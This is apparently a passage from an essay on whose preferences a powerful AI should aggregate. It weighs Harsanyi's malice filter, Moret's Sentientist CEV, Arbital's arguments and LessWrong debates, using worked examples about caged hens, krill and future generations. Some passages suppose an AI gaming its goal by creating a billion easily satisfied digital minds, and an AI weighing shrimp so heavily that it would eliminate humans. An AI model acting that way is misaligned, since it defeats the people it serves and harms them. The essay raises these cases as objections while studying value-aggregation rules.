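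Three people might attend a bullfight for different reasons. One admires the matador's skill and would be just as happy if the bull felt nothing. Another thinks the fight would be an empty show if the bull felt no pain or fear. The third wants to see an animal suffer. A filter on sadism should remove the third person's preference and keep the first's. The second person wants something that includes the pain, though not the pain for its own sake, and it's unclear from Harsanyi's list whether that counts as malice. All three paid the same ticket price, so the authority can't use what they paid to tell them apart.

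In practice, the filter may make little difference to the bull. If 10,000 spectators each gain 1 unit from the fight and the bull's losses are weighted at 0.01, the bull would have to lose more than a million units to outweigh the spectators' gains. Excluding the gains of 100 sadists would lower that figure by 1 percent.

The desire for revenge is harder to exclude, because people who want revenge usually think they are in the right. Suppose a farmer wants a wolf to die slowly because it killed his lambs. A quick death would protect his remaining lambs just as well, and a slow one wouldn't deter other wolves. Macé and colleagues cite a review which found that people don't consciously consider deterrence when deciding how to take revenge, and may take revenge in ways that deterrence can't explain. Harsanyi's filter would remove the farmer's wish as resentment. But he may sincerely believe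 that the wolf deserves to die slowly, and the authority has been counting the moral convictions of residents who think cages are wrong. To exclude his conviction and keep theirs, it has to judge which convictions are good.

Excluding resentment can also leave animals less protected. If the newcomer tortured the hen, many villagers would want him to suffer for it, and the authority would have to ignore that wish too.

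Feuds extend revenge to people who haven't been born, since a family might want the descendants of an old enemy to live in misery. With the more generous estimate of parental concern, a person born ten generations from now had a weight of about 0.107, and six people with the newcomer's coefficient would push that weight below zero. The filter does what a defender would hope in this case, since few people think anyone deserves to suffer for an ancestor's crimes.

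Envy is probably the most common of Harsanyi's four vices, and Russell shows that it works mathematically in much the same way as sadism. Say a woman has a coefficient of 0.3 for her great-grandson, but also minds by 0.1 for every unit by which he is better off than she is. If w is her well-being and g is his, her utility is

w + 0.3g − 0.1(g − w) = 1.1w + 0.2g

She will behave like someone without envy whose coefficient is 0.2 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.18. An authority that wanted to remove her envy would have to discover the 0.3, which it couldn't infer from how she trades his well-being against her own. Russell raises this difficulty and adds that pride and envy may be too closely tied to self-esteem to discard safely.

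She might also deny that it is envy. Future people may well be richer than those alive now, and she may think it unfair to ask a poor generation to save for a wealthy one. This is a respectable view about justice, and it can lead her to the same choices as envy would. If the authority excludes her preference, it gives future people more weight by disregarding a considered opinion. But if it counts preferences like hers, anyone who resents future people's good fortune can get that resentment counted by calling it fairness.

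People rarely envy hens, but human pride may affect how hens are treated. Russell mentions the theory that people's self-esteem depends partly on how their groups rank against others, and he includes species among those groups. Someone who enjoys belonging to the dominant species has a reason to want animals kept subordinate, even if he would never hurt one.

### Harm without malice

Shoppers buy eggs from caged hens to save $20 a year, and hardly any do so because the cages hurt the hens. A filter for sadistic preferences would therefore leave their preference in place. After excluding all malice, the authority in the egg region would still choose cages, because the $20 million in favor of cages exceeds the $15 million against them.

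Russell compares the sadistic owner with one who is merely indifferent to other people. The indifferent owner's machine will walk past a stranger having a heart attack so that the ice cream doesn't melt. He thinks the sadist is far worse, which is surely right for any single victim. But indifference may do more harm in total, because sadists are few and each can hurt only so many victims, while farms kill billions of animals a year for people who mostly wish the animals no harm.

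A stricter filter could remove every preference whose satisfaction hurts an animal. It would remove the wish for cheap eggs, and also the wish for bread, because harvesting grain kills mice. To remove such wishes only when the harm is large compared with the benefit, the authority would have to quantify the hen's own loss.

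## Counting animals and future people directly instead

An authority that has worked out how much cages harm the hens could add that figure to its sum. This would give the hens direct standing, which premise 4 of the reply rules out on the grounds that they would then have more weight than people think right. Defenders also have practical objections to direct standing, some of which are better than premise 4.

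### Adding the hens' own welfare

The economists Johansson-Stenman, in 2018, and Carlier and Treich, in 2020, proposed entering animals' welfare in the social sum itself. In the model of caring coefficients, this gives a voiceless being a direct weight, d, on top of whatever it gets from human concern:

effective weight = d + the sum of people's coefficients for that being

The hermit's d is 1, and until now a hen's has been 0. Barns benefit the egg region's hens by $40 million a year, and the residents' concern is worth $15 million, so the total value of barns is $15 million plus d times $40 million. This exceeds the $20 million saving from cages once d is more than 0.125, so the authority would reverse its decision if it counted hens' welfare directly at just over an eighth of the human rate.

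Estimating the $40 million is harder. An animal scientist could learn whether hens want a nest more than a perch by watching how hard they push against weighted doors to reach each one. But this doesn't show how a hen's wants compare with a person's wish for an extra $20.

Giving hens direct weight also creates a problem that the indirect route mostly avoids, because the authority's decisions affect how many hens there are. Suppose it costs $10 a year to keep one more hen in a good barn, and her pleasant life counts as $12 a year. Every extra hen adds $2 to the total, so the authority should fill the region with hens even if nobody wants their eggs. It could refuse to count hens that don't exist yet, but hens live for only a few years, so it would ignore most of the hens that a new barn will ever house.

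### Extrapolating every sentient being

Moret faces the same problem on a larger scale. His proposal, Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, extends Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition to every sentient being. The AI would build a detailed model of each mind, extrapolate what each being would want, and act where those extrapolated wishes agreed. This process would change only the models, so a hen's own intelligence would stay the same.

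Moret grants that nobody knows what a squirrel's extrapolated preferences would be. But he points out that people can't work out their own extrapolated preferences either, so a model of a human also needs abilities that the original lacks. That is true, but the difference in degree matters. A resident can recognise herself in a version of her that has visited a cage shed and thought about it for a month. A hen that could follow an argument about cages would have so little in common with the caged hen that it isn't obvious why she should decide for her.

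The simplest way to include beings who don't exist yet would be to satisfy the wishes of everyone the AI expects to exist after it acts. Moret thinks this would be disastrous, because the AI's actions help determine who will exist. Suppose it serves a million people with complicated and conflicting wishes. It could create a billion digital minds that want only for a certain light to stay on, and then leave the light on. About 99.9 percent of all these beings would then have everything they wanted, even if the AI ignored the million people.

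Moret's AI would instead act at any given time on the wishes of the beings that exist then. New beings' wishes would count once they came to exist. Existing beings would decide whom to create, and since they would know that the newcomers' wishes would count, they would have good reason not to create vast numbers of minds that care only about a light.

This works well for suffering that the AI can still stop. Moret worries, for example, that people might spread life to other planets and leave vast numbers of wild animals to suffer there. Under his rule, those animals' wishes would count as soon as the animals existed, and the AI would almost certainly help them.

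Moret's proposal works much less well for harms that nobody can undo. If nobody can move the region's buried drums, the people whose water they poison will join the base too late to object. The proposal eventually gives future people direct standing, but for the decisions that can hurt them most, they still have to rely on the concern of beings who are already alive.

Another option would be to count the unmet wishes of expected future beings as losses, while giving the AI no credit for wishes it satisfies. The AI would then gain nothing by creating minds that are easy to please. But it would have a reason to prevent future people from being born, since almost everyone has some unmet wishes.

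### What extrapolated animals might want

Arbital's second reason for leaving out extrapolated mammals is that their preferences could be very strange, so even people who care about mammals' welfare might regret giving them a say. In its hypothetical example, animals outvote humans and choose a world in which they become God-Emperors and rule over other, suffering animals.

Similar worries came up in a 2025 discussion of *Moral Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong about making AI a positive force for all sentient beings. Its writer had assumed that AI aligned with humans would benefit animals because humans care about them, but had come to doubt that this would do much for farmed animals, shrimp or insects. One participant asked whether anyone would really prefer an AI that counted the preferences of a group made up half of humans and half of spiders, since spiders seem to value a future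 with many prey dissolving in webs.

Moret replies that the creatures in the webs would count too. The wish to escape unbearable suffering is probably the strongest any being can have, and in a world of suffering prey, an enormous number of beings would have it. He concludes that the danger from predators is far smaller than the danger of leaving animals out.

That answer depends on weighing wishes by their strength, whereas Yudkowsky's AI would refrain from acting where wishes conflict. If hens are included in the base on those terms, a human consensus in favour of cages becomes a disagreement between humans and hens. The AI would then have no mandate to build cages or to open existing ones. Several participants thought that including predators, prey and parasites would leave very little for everyone to agree on.

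The strength of preferences also matters less when nobody suffers. If spiders' extrapolated preferences included covering every concert hall in webs, no victim's suffering would count against this, and humans might be outnumbered.

But strange wishes are a problem only for rules that count animals' wishes. An authority can include a hen's pain in its sum without working out what the hen would want for the Earth's future if it were enlightened. Arbital's second reason therefore counts against Moret's form of direct standing but not the economists' form.

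### Shrimp, krill and the choice of weights

Another participant in the LessWrong discussion warned that an AI might care so much about shrimp that it would want to eliminate humans. Someone replied that killing people can't be positive for all sentient beings, because it is bad for the people killed. The critic answered that the total outcome could still be better.

These two participants had different rules in mind. If the rule is to maximise total welfare, anyone can be sacrificed. A rule against making anyone worse off would prevent humans from being sacrificed for shrimp, but it would also prevent the removal of hens' cages, because a resident who doesn't care about hens would lose $20 a year.

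Under a rule that maximises the total, small differences in weight can decide whether small animals dominate. If each of Russell's 50,000 krill per human has a ten-thousandth of a person's weight, krill count for five times as much as humanity. They count for a twentieth as much if the weight is a millionth, and nobody knows enough about krill to choose between the two weights.

A large total of animal interests matters only where those interests conflict with people's. Krill, for example, are affected by how much people fish but not by which songs people sing. This should reassure a fisheries ministry more than the makers of a superintelligence, which might be able to use a concert's electricity to improve conditions for krill instead, so that even holding the concert would conflict with their interests.

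Somebody has to choose the weights, and critics in the discussion asked how anyone could judge whether a choice was fair. One supporter of including animals proposed that people shouldn't draw lines to get a result they already want. The colour of an animal's shell shouldn't affect its weight, because colour has little to do with how the animal's life feels. Intelligence might, because an animal that can worry about future pain suffers from the worry as well as the pain. This test rules out some weights, but it doesn't help much in deciding how much weight to give krill.

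A rule that counts only humans also needs weights, though people notice them less. A commenter on Arbital's page imagines several people arguing about whose preferences should count and how much. Alice wants equal weight for every living person. Carol, who is rich, wants weight in proportion to current influence. Dennis, who is old-fashioned, wants to include everyone who has ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, wants to include future generations. The egg region's authority has in effect sided with Carol, because it measures preferences by what people would pay, and rich residents can pay more.

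Moret warns that an AI that values digital minds may create a great many of them. If it then fails to detect their suffering, the result could be far worse than if it had never cared about them. An error might also make an AI pursue the exact opposite of its goal, which would be worse the more completely that goal covers what matters. Moret counts both risks as reasons against trying his own proposal, and admits that it isn't clear whether trying it would be best overall.

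### Overruling people who don't care

If the authority gives hens a direct weight of 0.2, barns are worth $23 million and it chooses them. Residents who prefer cheap eggs lose out, even though human preferences alone favoured cages. Moret considers the objection that his proposal is undemocratic for this reason. He replies that everyone affected by a decision has a claim to be represented in it, and that the objection assumes only humans have such claims.

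A defender who finds this unconvincing still has to explain why the hermit has direct standing. Nobody likes him, and his neighbours may think he deserves a weight of less than 1. The authority gives him a weight of 1 anyway, and overrules them whenever sparing him burdens them less than it benefits him. If giving a being more weight than people think right were a decisive objection to direct standing, it would count against the hermit's standing too. Premise 4 therefore needs a further reason why the authority may overrule people for the sake of a disliked man but not a hen.

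### Whose cooperation the builders need

Arbital's third reason for leaving mammals out doesn't depend on hens mattering any less than people. The builders of a powerful AI want to avoid a fight over who controls it, so they need a way of sharing influence that others will accept. An equal share for every living human is a *Schelling point*, an option that people can expect one another to settle on without negotiating. Those who care about animals can then use part of their share to protect them. If the builders wrote that protection in from the start, they would be taking sides against people who don't care about animals, who might not consider it just.

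Oliver Habryka defended this view in the discussion of *Moral Alignment*, where Julian Bradshaw and others objected to leaving animals out of the base. Habryka argued that the objection confuses morality with game theory. In his view, the base contains the parties who have to coordinate to get the AI built, and nobody has to coordinate with animals. He also argued that everyone would most like the AI to follow their own values alone, and that if people care about animals, their extrapolated wishes will reflect that concern.

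This new defence of the rule leaves out much of the old one. Hens could matter as much as people and still be outside the base, so the argument doesn't support premise 3, the claim that human concern protects hens enough. Its only claim is that demanding more could start a fight in which everybody loses. One participant imagined vegans insisting that animals be included, others insisting on God, trees or their dead ancestors, and nobody agreeing to anything until the strong overpowered the weak.

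The argument doesn't easily justify including every human in the base. If the base contains those whose cooperation the builders need, then heads of state and the staff of AI companies should count for far more than a subsistence farmer, who has about as little power to stop the project as an animal does. A participant sympathetic to the bargaining view raised this problem, and knew of no bargain that had ever given everyone in the world equal weight. The commenter on Arbital's page similarly argues that equal shares would take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved, which seems a poor way to win their cooperation.

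Habryka answered that people will have to inspect the AI's instructions, which favours simple principles, and that much of the world is already governed by something fairly close to "one person, one vote". He also thought almost any reasonable division was so much better than a fight that he wouldn't quibble over details. His critic still expected a few powerful people to negotiate something ad hoc. If the critic is right, both hens and most of humanity will depend on the concern of a small and unusual group.

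Arbital includes young children and tribes that have never heard of AI, though they can't oppose anybody. It gives four reasons: ignoring powerless people would be unkind, they will live in the future that the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence, and including them keeps the boundary simple. But animals will live in that future too, and Moret thinks ignoring them is just as unfair. The argument about relatives protects babies only through other people's preferences, so it would not protect an orphan who has nobody to take offence on its behalf. Simplicity is the best reason, because people can count living humans but can't agree on how many kinds of shrimp have feelings.

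Habryka thought the treatment of animals mattered, but that people could leave the question until they were much wiser, since the universe will last a long time and nobody should settle the question irreversibly now. A participant arguing the animals' side replied that it might be too late by then. Once an AI runs on humanity's extrapolated wishes, other beings can become sources of value in their own right only if those wishes allow it.

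Moret accepts part of the practical argument. He thinks that if some of those deciding strongly prefer a base of only humans, pushing for a wider one could provoke a backlash and leave animals worse off than if nobody had tried. That is a good reason for tact, and perhaps for settling for less, but it would apply equally to including women if the builders were all men who refused to share power with them.

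### A minimum, with human preferences above it

Settling for less could mean a mixed rule, which guarantees voiceless beings some minimum of protection and lets human preferences decide the rest. Whether this counts human concern twice depends on how the authority combines the two. In the egg case, the residents' concern gives the hens a weight of 0.375, and the authority chooses barns if the weight is above 0.5. Suppose it guarantees them 0.6:

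| | Concern as it is now | No concern | Concern rises to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences only | 0.375 | 0 | 1 |
| Minimum of 0.6, which concern can only raise | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Direct weight of 0.6 plus all concern | 0.975 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

Adding the two together can give hens more weight than people, which even a critic who wants equal consideration should reject. If the direct weight were 1, barns would be worth $55 million. The authority would then choose barns even if cages saved $50 million, although the hens' welfare is worth only $40 million under equal consideration.

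Only part of that $55 million is double counting. Suppose that $5 of each resident's $15 reflects her own distress and the other $10 reflects her belief that hens deserve better. Her distress is a separate loss from the hens', so the authority can count both. Her belief is about how much the hens' loss should matter, and an authority that gives that loss its full weight has already done what she asked. The authority should then value barns at $45 million. It could thus use Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment to decide what to add, if it had some way of splitting the $15.

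Setting a minimum weight that concern can raise but not lower avoids the problem without examining motives. It also achieves most of what a filter would. The man who hates one hen can't push her weight below 0.6, however many people join him, so the authority needn't decide whether he is a sadist. The disadvantage is that concern makes no difference until it exceeds the minimum. Residents could go from complete indifference to offering $20 each, and the authority would treat their hens the same as before.

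Laws usually set a cruder minimum by forbidding certain treatment outright. Banning the system that packs hens so tightly that many die doesn't require anyone to put a value on a hen's pain. It also avoids double counting, because once that system is ruled out, the residents' horror of it no longer affects the choice between cages and barns. But the ban doesn't help the hens in that choice, and somebody still has to decide what to forbid.

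Outright bans work fairly well for protecting future people. A rule against burying anything that will make the water undrinkable protects the twelfth generation before it exists. The rule doesn't reward anyone for creating easily satisfied minds, because it only limits harm. It needn't discourage births either, if it applies only to what people bury.

Arbital raises a different mixed rule, in which the AI would first extrapolate the wishes of animals as well as humans, and the project's contributors could then reject the result. This protects humans from animals' alarming wishes, but it guarantees the animals nothing. The contributors could only accept or reject the whole package, so one alarming provision might lead them to reject everything the animals had gained. Arbital again gives a political answer, that mammals aren't sponsoring the project and won't get angry if they are left out.

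### What developers write down

Companies that train AI models today have to give them some attitude to animals without extrapolating anyone's preferences. Dickens writes that leading developers' approach is less sophisticated than Yudkowsky's proposal and more like listing virtues for a model to uphold. He worries that this locks in the listed values.

A participant in *AI and animal welfare*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions a complaint that Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models has only one line on animal welfare. The participant expects any layer of consideration for animals to be thin, and to give way once it conflicts with something that people really care about, such as profit.

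The number of lines may not matter much. In the simulated harvest, mentioning morality in the briefing was enough to make most of the reasoning models spare nearly every animal, but sparing one took very little fuel. A principle requiring a model to consider animals' welfare gives them a form of direct standing, but unless it also specifies how much that welfare counts, the model has to supply the weight itself when barns would cost a farmer his profit.
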